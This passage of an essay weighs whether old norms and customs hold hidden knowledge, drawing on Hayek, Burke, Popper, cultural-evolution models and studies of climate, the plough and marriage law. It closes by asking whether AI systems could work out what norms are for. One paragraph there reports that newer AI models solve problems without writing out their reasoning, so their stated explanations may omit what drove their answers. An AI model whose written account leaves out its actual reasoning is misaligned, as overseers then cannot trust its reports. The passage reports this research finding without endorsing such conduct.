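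Most of the men still didn't sign their wives up, so mistaken beliefs about other men were only one obstacle. But the experiment undermines the idea that a widely kept norm pools people's judgments. An observer who took each wife staying at home as a sign of her husband's support for the norm would have concluded that most of the men supported it, when most opposed it.

### The value of an arbitrary rule

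A defender of custom can reply that even an arbitrary convention is useful. The traders on the beach do much better than people who wander around looking for one another, and they would lose something by moving. If the market moved gradually, everyone could expect to gain only 1.2 a week instead of 2 at the tipping point, when 40 percent were at the crossroads. Burke defended France's old internal boundaries on similar grounds.

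This is a good argument against changing a convention for a small improvement. Going to the crossroads is worth an extra 1 a week. Even if every week of the move were as bad as the worst one, the traders would make up their losses in less time than the move had taken. If the crossroads gave 2.1 instead of 3, making up the losses could take nearly ten times as long as the move. An organised change causes smaller losses, because fewer people go to the wrong place. Sweden had to pay for new road signs, but it avoided years in which some drivers kept left and others kept right.

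However, the argument supports having some shared rule. It would support the crossroads just as well if the traders already met there, since any settled meeting place lets a farmer know where to find the fishers. The argument also gives no reason to think that the custom holds knowledge, because the traders would keep going to the beach even if it were a bad place for a market.

People often cannot tell whether an old rule is only a convention or also does something useful. A pledge by a limited number of families to drop the rule can help them find out. Members have enough company to make the change bearable, and their neighbours can see what happens to them. When members' daughters in the natural-foot societies found husbands, parents who had not joined could see that a girl with natural feet could marry.

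## Do tested norms still work when conditions change?

A norm can serve people well for centuries and then stop being useful within a few years. Hayek allowed for this in a single clause, writing that the rules people had come to follow helped more of them survive, "given the kind of environment in which man lived". A test shows how a rule works in conditions like those of the test. If the fish that spawned off the village each spring have moved up the coast, the villagers can learn little from two centuries of good catches about what the spring fishing closure will do for them next year.

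When a norm fitted past conditions but doesn't fit present ones, the problem is usually called mismatch. Someone who raises it can still accept that the norm once passed a fair test and served everyone. The earlier calculation of survival odds ignored mismatch by assuming that a good norm stays good for a thousand years. Conditions can also change because people or crops move, as when manioc reached West African cooks who had no tested way of preparing it.

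### When does it pay to copy one's elders?

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, worked out when copying beats learning afresh, using an imaginary species he called the snerdwump. His model also works with fishers. Suppose each fisher chooses for life between fishing inshore and offshore. The right choice gains ten fish a week and the wrong one loses ten. An investigator always finds out which is right, but the effort reduces the weekly gain from ten fish to six. A copier spends no effort and does whatever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did. In one generation out of five, an upheaval makes either place equally likely to be the better one.

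If nearly everyone investigates, a copier gets an answer only one generation old. That answer is still good unless there has just been an upheaval, so copiers average eight fish and their numbers grow. If everyone copied, nobody would check the sea, the answers would go out of date, and copiers would average nothing.

In general, let *b* be the gain from the right choice, *c* the cost of investigating, *u* the chance of an upheaval and *x* the share of copiers. A copier's answer came from an investigator *t* generations back with probability *x*^(*t* − 1) × (1 − *x*), and no upheaval has happened since with probability (1 − *u*)^*t*. Adding up over all values of *t* gives a copier's average gain:

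*b*(1 − *x*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *x*(1 − *u*))

Copying spreads until this equals the investigator's *b* − *c*, which happens when

*x* = (*c* − *ub*) / (*c*(1 − *u*))

With the fishers' numbers, *x* is 62.5 percent. At that point copiers and investigators both average six fish, the same as everyone would get if nobody copied. So copying can spread because it benefits individual copiers, yet leave the population no better off. Like the followers of tradition in Vermeule's Burkean paradox, the copiers add no knowledge of their own.

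A population can have most people copying others and most behaving suitably only if conditions are very steady. In an example Rogers calculated, equivalent to 90 percent of people copying and 95 percent behaving suitably, the environment could change only once every 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for human beings.

Rogers thought human culture was obviously useful, and listed things his model left out that might explain why. People may prefer to copy those who are doing well, or behaviour that seems to work. They may improve on what they copy, and they may investigate only when the evidence is easy to interpret. In *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995), Boyd and Richerson showed that copying raises average fitness if people copy only when their own evidence is unclear, or if they improve on what they copied.

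Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed another repair in *Critical Social Learning* (2007), in which people copy first and investigate only if the result disappoints them. Suppose the fishers have many grounds to choose from, and each upheaval moves the best one. Checking whether a parent's ground is still the best reduces a fisher's catch by one fish, and finding the new best ground reduces it by the usual four. A fisher who always checks first then averages 10 − 1 − (0.2 × 4), or 8.2 fish, which is much better than six. But if checking reduced the catch by more than 3.2 fish, fishers would do better to ignore the parent's choice and investigate from the start. Tradition makes everyone better off here only because checking whether it still works reduces the catch so little.

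The model covers techniques whose success for one person does not depend on how many others use them. Rogers warned that this probably makes it a poor guide to social behaviour. For example, a trader who correctly works out that the crossroads would be a better place for the market gains nothing by going there alone.

### Seventy generations of weather

In the model, if upheavals came in one generation out of ten, 83 percent of the fishers would copy. At three in ten, 36 percent would, and at four in ten, none would. If the model is right, people whose ancestors lived in less stable conditions should care less about tradition, and researchers can test this.

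Giuliano and Nunn (2021) tested this in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* using climate history. They took existing temperature reconstructions, based on tree rings, ice cores, corals and other traces, and divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy twenty-year generations. For each part of the world, they calculated how much the average temperature varied between generations. They then used records of where some 1,300 ethnic groups had traditionally lived to estimate how unstable the climate had been for people's ancestors.

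The World Values Survey asks people how closely they resemble someone who thinks it is important to follow the customs handed down by family or religion, on a scale from 1 to 6. Average scores were lower in countries whose people's ancestors lived in less stable climates. Each standard deviation of instability lowered a country's average by 0.2 points, after adjusting for income, distance from the equator and other factors. That is about a third of the typical difference between countries. Among ethnic groups living in the same country, the effect was less than 0.1 points.

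Old habits also lasted longer where the climate had been steady. In the country with the steadiest ancestral climate, a share of women in the labour force that was 10 percentage points higher in 1970 was associated with a share 6.6 points higher in 2012. In the country with the least steady climate, the 1970 share did not predict the 2012 share. Cousin marriage and polygamy followed the same pattern. In the United States, about 32 percent of immigrants' daughters had a husband from their mother's country, and the likelihood fell by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of instability in that country's ancestral climate. The effect was weaker for immigrants' sons, and in one of the two estimates it could have been due to chance.

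Other economists challenged the results for individuals. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the article's descriptions with its computer code and listed 26 discrepancies. After correcting what they could, they found that nine of the seventeen main estimates were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found that the 1930 census data recorded no speakers of an Indigenous language in 68 of 83 Native American groups, probably because census-takers had not asked most of them.

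Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, replied that most of these corrections were different choices about whom to include. Some of the corrections dropped everyone outside the larger cities, which makes little sense in a study of tradition. Giuliano and Nunn conceded that several of their estimates for Native American languages became much weaker without rural residents. Their reply is convincing about rural America, and one of the most direct tests, of whether immigrant parents pass their language to their children, gave a stronger result in the critics' own sample. But an effect that depends this much on the choice of sample is probably smaller or less general than the original article suggested. The critics did not re-examine the comparisons between countries.

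Even if the findings are right, they show how much people value tradition, not whether the traditions are any good. People who trust tradition by temperament may also have inherited that trust from ancestors who lived in a steady climate centuries ago, and may now be applying it to economies that change every decade.

One result lends some support to the case for custom. In North America, where tree rings record drought year by year, Indigenous groups whose lands had more variable weather *within* a generation were, if anything, more likely to have kept their languages. Giuliano and Nunn suggest that erratic years make it harder to learn from one's own experience. A farmer who sees a wet year, two droughts and a flood cannot easily tell whether a new way of planting works, and may do better to follow a rule based on many such years.

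### What the plough left behind

In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed that some present-day beliefs about women began with the use of the plough. Where people farmed with hoes or digging sticks, women did much of the work. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal pulling it. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did, and it can't be done safely while looking after a small child. Men therefore took over the work in the fields while women worked at home, and people came to believe that home was women's natural place.

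Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, asked whether unequal views of men and women outlasted plough farming. In surveys from around 2000, the share of people who agreed that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce ranged from 3.6 percent in Iceland to 99.6 percent in Egypt. The researchers matched answers like these to records of which peoples had traditionally used the plough. Descendants of plough users held less equal views, and fewer of the women among them had jobs, owned firms or took part in politics, even compared with other people in the same district.

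Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues used differences in soil and climate, as the study of American slavery did with cotton land. Wheat, barley and rye benefit from ploughing much more than sorghum and millet do, and land suited to the first three crops predicted both plough use and less equal views of men and women today. The researchers also compared children of immigrants in Europe and the United States who had grown up under the same laws and in the same job markets. Those with plough-using ancestors still held less equal views, so their parents had probably passed the beliefs on.

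Studies of this kind can mislead because neighbouring countries resemble one another in many ways. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) warns that it is hard to rule out that these resemblances produce the correlations. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, accounted for them and still found the effect of the plough. Baiardi and Naghi (2024), in *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles*, reanalysed the data with more flexible statistical methods and found a larger effect than the original study had.

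The effect is real but modest. According to figures from the original study, quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024), a history of ploughing accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in women's employment, 11 percent in their ownership of firms and 3 percent in their role in politics. Europeans ploughed for millennia, yet their views of women's work changed a great deal in the late twentieth century.

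Besides keeping women out of jobs, the belief may have contributed to sex-selective abortion, infanticide and the neglect of girls. Giuliano, Alesina and Nunn (2018), in *Traditional agricultural practices and the sex ratio today*, found that descendants of plough users have more males for every female, and they attribute the imbalance to these practices. It is greater among older people, which might mean that the preference for boys is fading, or only that the effects of neglect add up over a lifetime.

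If Boserup was right, dividing labour between men and women once made sense as a way to grow wheat, but it gives no guidance about who should work in an office. Alesina and colleagues suggest that the belief in this division lasted partly because people built laws and industries around it, and partly because it is a rule of thumb, which saves people from working out what to do in each new situation. People therefore go on using it in situations where it was never tested.

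### Is the new rule any better tested?

A defender of custom can answer that change weakens the evidence for reforms as well as for customs. If conditions have changed so much that our grandparents' experience no longer applies, they may soon change so much that a reform designed now will be out of date before anyone knows whether it worked.

This is a good reply, and it is stronger than the models suggest, because their investigators never make mistakes. Suppose the fishers who investigate pick the right place only three times in four. They then average one fish instead of six, and copying spreads to about 94 percent of fishers. But the copiers also average one fish, because they inherit the investigators' mistakes. Unreliable inquiry therefore gives people more reason to rely on tradition while making that tradition worse.

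The reply therefore supports small, reversible trials, such as opening one bay for one spring, more than it supports keeping the old rule.

### Keeping promises and closing fisheries

The defender can also say that some rules depend less on circumstances than others. The spring closure is useful only if a certain fish spawns in a certain bay in certain weeks, but keeping promises is useful wherever people make plans that rely on one another and cannot watch one another all the time. That was as true of potters trading for salt as it is of people who buy from strangers by post. Hayek trusted abstract rules of this sort most, because they help people pursue purposes that nobody could have listed in advance.

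General rules have usually been tested in more varied conditions as well. People have tried keeping promises, for example, in different climates, under different governments, and in good and bad harvests. A rule that has worked in fifty different settings is more likely to work in a new one than a rule that has worked for just as long in a single bay.

However, a general rule may settle very little. Almost everyone agrees that people should keep their promises. It is harder to decide whether a bankrupt person must keep paying creditors for life, or whether a customer is bound by forty pages of conditions that nobody expects them to read. Older societies dealt with the first question by imprisoning debtors, and the second didn't arise. A rule that covers such cases in more detail depends more on particular facts, so it can go out of date sooner.

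Whether a rule stays useful in new conditions depends on whether the facts that made it useful still hold, not on how generally people state it. Arm strength mattered for ploughing but matters for few jobs now. "A woman's place is in the home" did harm well beyond farming because it is much more general than "men drive the oxen". People still have to rely on strangers, so rules that help them do so are still useful.

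### Sex before and after the pill

Someone who wonders whether an old norm still fits can ask four questions:

1. What problem did the norm deal with?
2. Do people still have that problem?
3. Have the means of dealing with it changed?
4. If people dropped the norm and this turned out to be a mistake, how soon would they notice?

Norms against sex before marriage are a good test of these arguments because one of the relevant conditions changed quickly when American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960.

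Norms against sex before marriage plausibly served to prevent births to women who had no husband to help support the child. Before reliable contraception this was a serious danger, especially for the poor. On this reading, the problem remains, but the pill gives people a much easier way to deal with it, and a strict ban now does them more harm than good. In *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner argued that parents stopped shaming their daughters for this reason. By their figures, about 6 percent of American women in 1900 had had sex before marriage by the age of nineteen, compared with about 75 percent a century later.

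The change also brought benefits. In *The Power of the Pill* (2002), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz compared American states that gave young unmarried women access to the pill at different times, mostly around 1970. They found that women with earlier access married later and were more likely to enter professions such as law and medicine.

The other reading is that the norms not only prevented births but also put pressure on men. In a 1996 study, George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz pointed out that an American man who got his girlfriend pregnant in the 1950s was generally expected to marry her. Once women could use the pill or have an abortion, many men came to see a pregnancy as the woman's own choice, and women who wanted a promise of marriage in case of pregnancy found it harder to get. By their estimate, the decline of these marriages accounted for about three-quarters of the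 rise in the share of white women's first births outside marriage between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, and about three-fifths of the rise among Black women. Someone who thought the norm only prevented births would not have predicted that better contraception would come with more births outside marriage.

This case strongly supports the defender's warning that an old norm may do things nobody has noticed, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the norm. Men's wages and women's jobs were also changing in those years, so contraception may explain only part of what happened. Many of the hurried marriages were unhappy, and the norm had always punished women more harshly than men. Akerlof and his colleagues themselves thought that taking contraception away again would do harm.

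The fourth question explains why the two sides still disagree. A couple learn within months whether their contraception has failed, but the full effects of changing a norm on children take twenty or thirty years to appear, as with a rule about divorce. The evidence for dropping the ban on sex before marriage is fairly good, because people can now achieve its main purpose in another way and quickly check whether it has worked. The evidence for dropping the expectation that both parents will provide for a child is much weaker. That expectation is also the more general rule, and it depends on the fact that children need many years of care, which the pill did not change.

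## How can a tradition be criticised from within?

Anyone who respects inherited norms but accepts that some are unjust or out of date needs a way to tell which ones to change. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek proposed "immanent criticism", in which people judge one rule by how well it fits the other rules they live by, taking those other rules for granted for the moment.

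### One rule against the rest

Hayek imagined a society whose custom lets a farmer drain water onto a neighbour's land, even though this repeatedly disrupts the neighbour's plans. One considerate farmer starts keeping the water back, and other people's plans then go wrong less often. The new practice therefore fits the society's other rules better than the old one, and it may spread.

Hayek considered two rules a good fit mainly when people who obey both can carry out their plans without getting in one another's way, rather than when the rules are logically consistent. This depends partly on circumstances, since the drainage custom does little harm where farms are far apart. Even rules that contradict each other can fit if everyone knows which takes priority, as when an ambulance may break the speed limit.

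To find a rule that fits badly with others, Hayek adapted the philosopher Immanuel Kant's test of whether people could want a rule to apply to every case of its kind. In Hayek's version, people consider whether they could apply the rule generally without giving up another rule they are not prepared to sacrifice. The test is not about what would happen if everyone did the same thing at once, because most harmless actions would then be a nuisance. A feeling that a particular decision is unjust is a good place to start, but the feeling may turn out to be wrong.

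People can use the test to reject particular rules, but not to build a whole system from nothing. Hayek compared this to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers approach the truth by eliminating false theories. Hayek thought people who kept applying the test might eventually transform their whole system of rules.

### Who owns a wife's wages?

English law on married women's property is a good test of the method. In 1850 a seamstress owned her wages until she married, after which her husband owned whatever she earned. A critic could take as given the rules that adults own what they earn, may spend it as they like and must pay their own debts. These rules already applied to men, spinsters and widows, so wives were an exception.

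The old law that gave a wife's wages to her husband is general in form, because it covers every wife and names nobody. It fails only if the critic asks whether it could apply to every married person, since husband and wife would then have to swap wages, which nobody wanted. A defender of the law therefore needed a reason to treat wives differently, and could point to the husband's duty to support his wife and pay her debts. If the critic holds that duty fixed, the old law fits rather well, so the result depends on which rules the critic accepts without question.

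Another part of English law weakened this defence. Some courts had long allowed rich families to put a daughter's property in a trust that her husband could not control, so judges already accepted that a wife could have property of her own. The jurist A. V. Dicey later described the reforms as giving poor women what the rich had arranged for their daughters.

Hayek was right that a rule's effects depend on the rules around it, as Parliament's reforms of married women's property show. In 1870 Parliament let wives keep their wages and freed husbands from debts their wives had run up before marriage. But much of what a woman owned at her wedding still passed to her husband, so a woman who owed money could marry and leave her creditors with nothing to claim from her or her husband. In 1874 Parliament made husbands liable again, up to the value of what they had received, and in 1882 it gave wives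 full ownership.

### When judges cannot turn back

Hayek admitted that judge-made law can develop badly and be unable to correct itself. He called its development "a sort of one-way street" because people rely on earlier decisions, and it would be unfair to judge their past dealings by a new rule. A legislature can avoid this unfairness by announcing the new rule in advance. The Married Women's Property Act 1882 did this by giving women who were already married full rights only over property they acquired later.

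Hayek thought the most common reason legislators had to step in was that members of one class had developed the law and mistaken their own views for justice. His examples were the rules between master and servant, landlord and tenant, creditor and debtor, and businesses and their customers. In the first two cases, one side had supplied nearly all the judges. He could have added husbands and wives, since every English judge was a man. Hayek thus conceded a good deal to Mill's objection that the powerful shape norms, but he denied that the only cure for a bias is an opposite bias.

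Hayek also refused to call himself a conservative. In *Why I am Not a Conservative*, the postscript to *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he mainly objected that conservatives can slow a society down but cannot offer it another direction, so they end up following a path that others have chosen. He also accused them of fearing change, trusting authority as long as decent people hold it, and rejecting well-supported discoveries whose consequences they dislike. He thought conservative writers had understood how institutions grow but admired such growth only in the past. He wrote that abuses "are no better for having long been established". Lemieux (2022), in *F.A. Hayek*, suggests that readers may find Hayek more conservative in the first volume of his later work, *Law, Legislation and Liberty*.

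### What counts as a mistake?

In his 1951 lecture *Political Education*, Oakeshott described politics as the "pursuit of intimations", meaning that reformers should look for changes that a society's existing arrangements already suggest. His example was votes for women. He thought the only convincing argument for them was that the law already treated women as full members of society in most other ways, so denying them the vote was incoherent. He considered arguments from natural right irrelevant.

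By Oakeshott's reasoning, the case for giving women the vote would have been weaker if Britain had also kept them from owning property, attending university and practising medicine, because its arrangements would have been more coherent. This has the unattractive implication that the worse a society treats a group, the less the group's members can appeal to in its traditions. Most traditions also support more than one conclusion, and keeping women out of Parliament was consistent with many old British habits.

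In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering". He argued that reformers should look for the worst avoidable suffering instead of planning an ideal society, make a limited change, compare the results with what they expected, and correct their mistakes. Hayek thought Popper meant much the same thing that he himself meant by tinkering with parts of a system, but he disliked the word "engineering" because it suggests someone who knows all the relevant facts.

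The three approaches differ in what they count as evidence of error. Suppose a husband in 1850 spends his wife's wages on drink. Popper would point to their hungry children. Hayek would point out that she could not rely on keeping what she earned, as other workers could. Oakeshott would point out that the law already protected richer wives. If no woman had ever owned or expected to own anything, the hungry children would be the only evidence left. Popper's approach is therefore better at detecting harms that people have grown used to. But a reformer who looked only at the children might have missed the problem with debts in the act of 1870, which Hayek's method would have helped to reveal.

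### Burke as a reformer

Burke wrote in the *Reflections* that a state "without the means of some change" has no means of preserving itself. He had already acted on this belief in 1780, when he proposed to abolish many useless posts in the royal household and the government because ministers used them to win the votes of members of Parliament. He said an earlier attempt to reform the royal kitchens had failed because the man who turned the king's roasting spit was a member of Parliament.

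This was immanent criticism in practice. Burke took as given the monarchy and Parliament's duty to check it, and attacked the jobs that stopped Parliament from doing so. He treated some posts held for life as property, and proposed to let the holders keep them until they died. Parliament passed a reduced version of his plan in 1782, the year he drafted his speech against changing how its members were elected.

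In the trial of Warren Hastings, which ran from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal, Burke also used a standard from outside the tradition. Hastings had argued that rulers in India had always held arbitrary power. Burke first appealed to the same tradition, saying that Islamic law bound rulers as well as subjects. He added that nobody anywhere can rightfully hold arbitrary power, an argument that would have applied even if Indian law had allowed a governor to do whatever he liked.

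### Ending slavery by degrees

In his *Sketch of the Negro Code*, drafted in 1780, Burke proposed to end both the slave trade and slavery in the British West Indies as soon as this could happen without "great inconveniences". Officials would inspect slave ships and pay a bounty to captains who lost no more than one captive in thirty. In the colonies, a Protector of Negroes would prosecute cruelty, and owners could not sell husbands and wives separately. Enslaved people aged thirty or more could buy their freedom if they had three children born in marriage and a minister's certificate of good behaviour. But magistrates could sell a freed person back into slavery for repeated idleness or drunkenness.

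Burke's plan set no date for the end of slavery, and it made enslaved people pay their owners for their freedom. He also believed that slavery had left them unready for freedom and in need of training under compulsion. In 1780, though, abolition seemed what he later called "a very chimerical project", and no organised campaign for it existed. A law that kept more people alive and families together would have been a real improvement if officials had enforced it.

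In 1792 Henry Dundas, the home secretary, persuaded the House of Commons to vote for abolishing the slave trade gradually, and a week later Burke sent him his old plan. In his covering letter Burke wrote that humanity would gain more if slavery and the trade were "regulated and reformed" than if either were destroyed. Smith, in *Edmund Burke’s Negro Code*, calls this attitude a puzzle, because Burke had spoken strongly for ending the trade immediately when the campaign began in 1788. William Wilberforce, who led that campaign in Parliament, recalled in *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade* (1807) that Burke had told the Commons he consigned the plan to the flames. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book about Burke and the West Indies, finds that he was less inhibited in his campaigns over India, and notes his concern for the islands' value to Britain.

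The Commons chose 1796 as the date for ending the trade, but the Lords did not agree, and Parliament did not abolish it until 1807. Meanwhile, British ships took over half a million more Africans from their homes. Historians dispute how much of this delay was Dundas's fault. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "great delayer". *Henry Dundas and Abolition* (2021), published by Arniston House, the Dundas family's ancestral home, maintains that his gradual approach was right. War with France would probably have made any abolition harder to pass after 1793.

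Wilberforce complained that defenders of the slave trade were using Burke's plan to prolong it. He also argued that gradual abolition would not bring even gradual improvement. A planter who hoped to buy more Africans next year had little reason to look after the people he already held. A complete ban would force him to feed them better and work them less. Under gradual abolition, African traders would likewise put off finding other business, and a slow British withdrawal would give other nations time to raise the money to take over.

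This is a good argument against half-measures, but Burke had already doubted part of it. He told Dundas that he could not trust an "abstract principle", such as the idea that planters who could no longer import enslaved people would make sure the enslaved population sustained itself. He wanted specific rules and officials to enforce them. He was right about this, as the enslaved population kept shrinking in most of the sugar colonies after 1807.

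Wilberforce wanted slavery itself to end gradually. Heyrick attacked this position in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824). According to the preface to a later American edition, leading abolitionists had until then expected slavery to fade away once the slave trade ended. Instead, Parliament had to abolish slavery by law in 1833.

Burke was wise to see that the slave trade and slavery had to end together, and that a law does little unless someone enforces it. But going slowly is useful mainly when people learn from each step or need time to prepare for the next. By 1792 Parliament did not need an experiment to learn that slavery was wrong, and the enslaved people who suffered while it waited had no vote on the delay.

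### Can anyone judge the whole system?

In 1977 the American economist James Buchanan objected that Hayek left people no standpoint from which to judge the basic rules as a whole. Buchanan's own standard was whether everyone living under the rules could have agreed to them. *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* mentions a harsher version of the charge, that Hayek's theory requires "blind submission" to whatever emerges without a plan. That goes too far, because immanent criticism lets people question any rule, though not all of them at once.

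Buchanan's objection is harder to answer. If a society's rules on work, marriage, worship and land all assume that some people are born inferior, a rule that stops those people from owning land conflicts with none of the others. Few traditions are so consistent. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, could hold Americans to their own Declaration of Independence, but only because their tradition happened to include it.

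Hayek accepted this limit on his method. He imagined finding an unconscious old Inuit man whose group had left him to die at the start of its winter migration, according to its custom and with his consent. Hayek thought reviving him would be wrong unless one could take him into a different society and provide for him there. He defended the morals of an open society, in which the same rules protect everyone, only to people who wanted to keep living in one.

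Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work* (2009) examines the case of a walled community that will not let its members leave. Competition between communities works only if people can choose between them, but requiring every community to let its members leave relies on a universal principle of justice. Hayek could answer that freedom to leave belongs to his own tradition. That gives him a reason to value it, but the community's elders may not share his tradition, so he would have to argue that the principle is right for them too. In the postscript, Hayek came close to admitting that he used such a standard when he said that a liberal values old American institutions mainly because they match his ideals, not because they are old.

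Small changes can also miss a better system. The fishers who shared both their nets and their catch would have lost by changing either rule alone but gained by changing both. Burke made a similar point about his code when he told Dundas that its parts depended on one another and would be of "little or no use" separately.

Hayek's partial answer was that reformers needed a picture of the whole order they were aiming at, even if it looked utopian, so that their separate changes would add up. He noted that Britain achieved complete free trade about seventy years after Adam Smith had considered it as unlikely as Utopia. But free trade was an easy case, because removing one tariff usually does some good even if the others remain. Popper's advice is more useful for a case like the fishers' nets, since one village could try both changes at once while its neighbours watched.

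### Hayek's own constitution

In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek designed a constitution with two elected assemblies. The first would run the government, and the second would make only general rules of conduct. People would vote for the second assembly once in their lives, in the year they turned forty-five, and would choose someone their own age. Its members would serve a single fifteen-year term, with a fifteenth of them leaving each year, so their average age would be about fifty-two. Hayek hoped that these arrangements would free members from party discipline and from the need to win favours for their supporters.

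Critics have found this odd from Hayek, who said that people can only tinker with the rules they inherit. Cato Unbound concludes that he had no choice but to design. Hayek could reply that he had always distinguished the rules of conduct that grow up among people from the rules of an organisation, such as a parliament, which people have to design. He also said that he was not proposing the scheme for any country with a firmly established constitutional tradition.

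This reply removes most of the contradiction, but the scheme remains untested. Nobody had ever chosen lawmakers this way, and Hayek taught that people can seldom foresee how a new rule will work alongside existing ones. He thought the scheme might help new countries that had copied Western democracy without the unwritten habits that restrain governments elsewhere, but people there would also have the fewest shared habits to fall back on if it went wrong.

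## Could a reasoning machine work out what a norm is for?

Burke and Hayek assumed that only humans, with their limited memories and short lives, would try to work out what an old rule is for. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now read far more than any scholar and carry out long investigations on their own. If such a system could establish what the village's spring fishing closure does, the villagers would have less reason to rely on the closure's age.

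The claim that nobody can rebuild a norm's function by reasoning combines five obstacles:

1. The norm has too many consequences for anyone to work out.
2. The relevant facts are scattered among many people.
3. Nobody has ever put some of the knowledge into words.
4. The rival rules that failed left few records.
5. Some effects appear only when people change the norm.

An AI system might remove one of these and do nothing about another.

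### Following a rule and explaining it

A machine can absorb a norm by learning from examples of human behaviour to act or judge as people do. It can also analyse the norm by collecting evidence about its effects. For example, a villager who stays ashore in April because everyone else does has absorbed the fishing closure, while a biologist who counts fish eggs in the bay to measure the closure's effects is analysing it.

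Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, first learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested how well they had picked up ordinary manners. For 555 combinations of an action and a setting, the researchers measured how close each model and each person came to the average human rating of how appropriate the action was. GPT-4.5 came closer than every human participant. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 percent of people, GPT-5 better than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 percent.

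The test favours the models a little, because a person's rating reflects personal tastes that disappear in an average. It also measures only absorption. A model could predict that villagers will shout at anyone who fishes in April, and the prediction would be equally accurate whether the closure protects the fish or once suited a chief who wanted his barley planted. An average can also hide disagreement. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models can "flatten the diversity of human responses" and take on one culture's norms more than another's. If a custom suits a village's men and harms its women, the average opinion of it is a poor guide to its effects.

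This kind of machine resembles Hayek's account of the mind. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he described the mind as a network of nerve cells whose connections change with experience until the network sorts events into kinds. Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the first neural networks, cited the book in 1958. Hayek concluded that people act on many rules they cannot state.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people as language models. On their theory, a person acts by completing a pattern, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" People can keep some norms, such as laws, in mind and reason about them, but they hold most norms in the trained network itself and find these hard to put into words. Norms of this second kind are close to what Burke meant by prejudice.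 The argument for the theory is mainly that it explains the known facts about norms more simply than theories in which people weigh costs and benefits, which does not show that brains work this way. But if the theory is even roughly right, a machine that has absorbed a tradition has absorbed its mistakes along with its wisdom, and can tell them apart no better than the people who inherited the tradition.

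### A billion combinations

AI helps most with the amount of calculation required. A village deciding which of its thirty customs to keep would have to compare whole sets of customs, because each custom's effects depend on the others. There are 2^30 possible sets, or a little over a billion. No council could consider them all, but a computer that ran a thousand simple simulations a second would finish in about twelve days.

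The simulation's results would be only as good as its assumptions. Someone would still have to find out how carefully fishers look after a shared net, or how many of them would slip out at night if there were no fines.

### Facts that only the villagers have

An AI system can reduce the problem of scattered facts. It could read every logbook and harbour record on the coast, compare them with satellite measurements of the sea, and interview all the fishers in their own dialect in an afternoon. Hayek used the term "synoptic delusion" for the fiction that one mind could know all the relevant facts. That fiction is less far-fetched for such a machine than it was for a ministry in 1945.

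A reasoning machine would still lack some facts. People often don't know what they would give up for something until they have to choose, so a fisher may be unable to say what an April morning at sea is worth to him until somebody offers to trade him one. People may also lie. Fishers who suspect that their answers will decide next year's quota will report whatever gets them a larger one, and those who are afraid of the chief will praise his rules to any interviewer who might repeat what they say. Checking their answers against market sales would expose some of these lies, but it wouldn't reveal the opinions they keep to themselves.

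Adam Thierer applies Hayek's argument to AI policy in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 2026). AI developers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to behave in ways that fit human goals and values. Thierer argues that alignment "is not a computable math equation", and that people who treat it as one will end up demanding the sort of control that central planners wanted. He opposes licensing, pauses in AI development and public ownership of AI companies.

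He is right that nobody has a complete list of what everyone values. But a company that trains one model for hundreds of millions of users is also making a central plan, so Hayek's argument gives no reason to fear governments more than companies. Hayek also accepted rules of conduct that apply to everyone, and relied on legislatures to correct bad ones. Whether a particular safety rule is wise depends on how dangerous the technology is, and we cannot judge that danger from Hayek's argument about knowledge.

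### What nobody has put into words

In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of unspoken knowledge. The first is unspoken only because nobody has asked for it, and a new question brings it out. The second disappears when someone spells it out, as when Polanyi's pianist falters because he thinks about his fingers. Their proof concerns a type of computer memory, and two of them work for the company that sells it, so it is weak evidence about people. The distinction is still useful, because a patient interviewer, human or machine, can draw out the first kind, while a machine could study the second from recordings without asking the pianist anything.

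This reduces the obstacle but does not remove it, because the knowledge may move from people who cannot state it to a network that does not state it either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers have mostly judged how a model reached an answer by reading the reasoning it writes out. Newer models solve more problems without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. So a model's written explanation of a norm may leave out part of what led to its answer.

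A network has one advantage over a village, which is that researchers can measure the activity inside it, change one part and run it again. They can't do this with two hundred years of village history. Lindsey's team does this kind of work on networks.

### Where the numbers came from

People have usually lost the history of why a rule took its present form. In October 2026 an AI system recovered such a history, though for a set of numbers rather than a norm.

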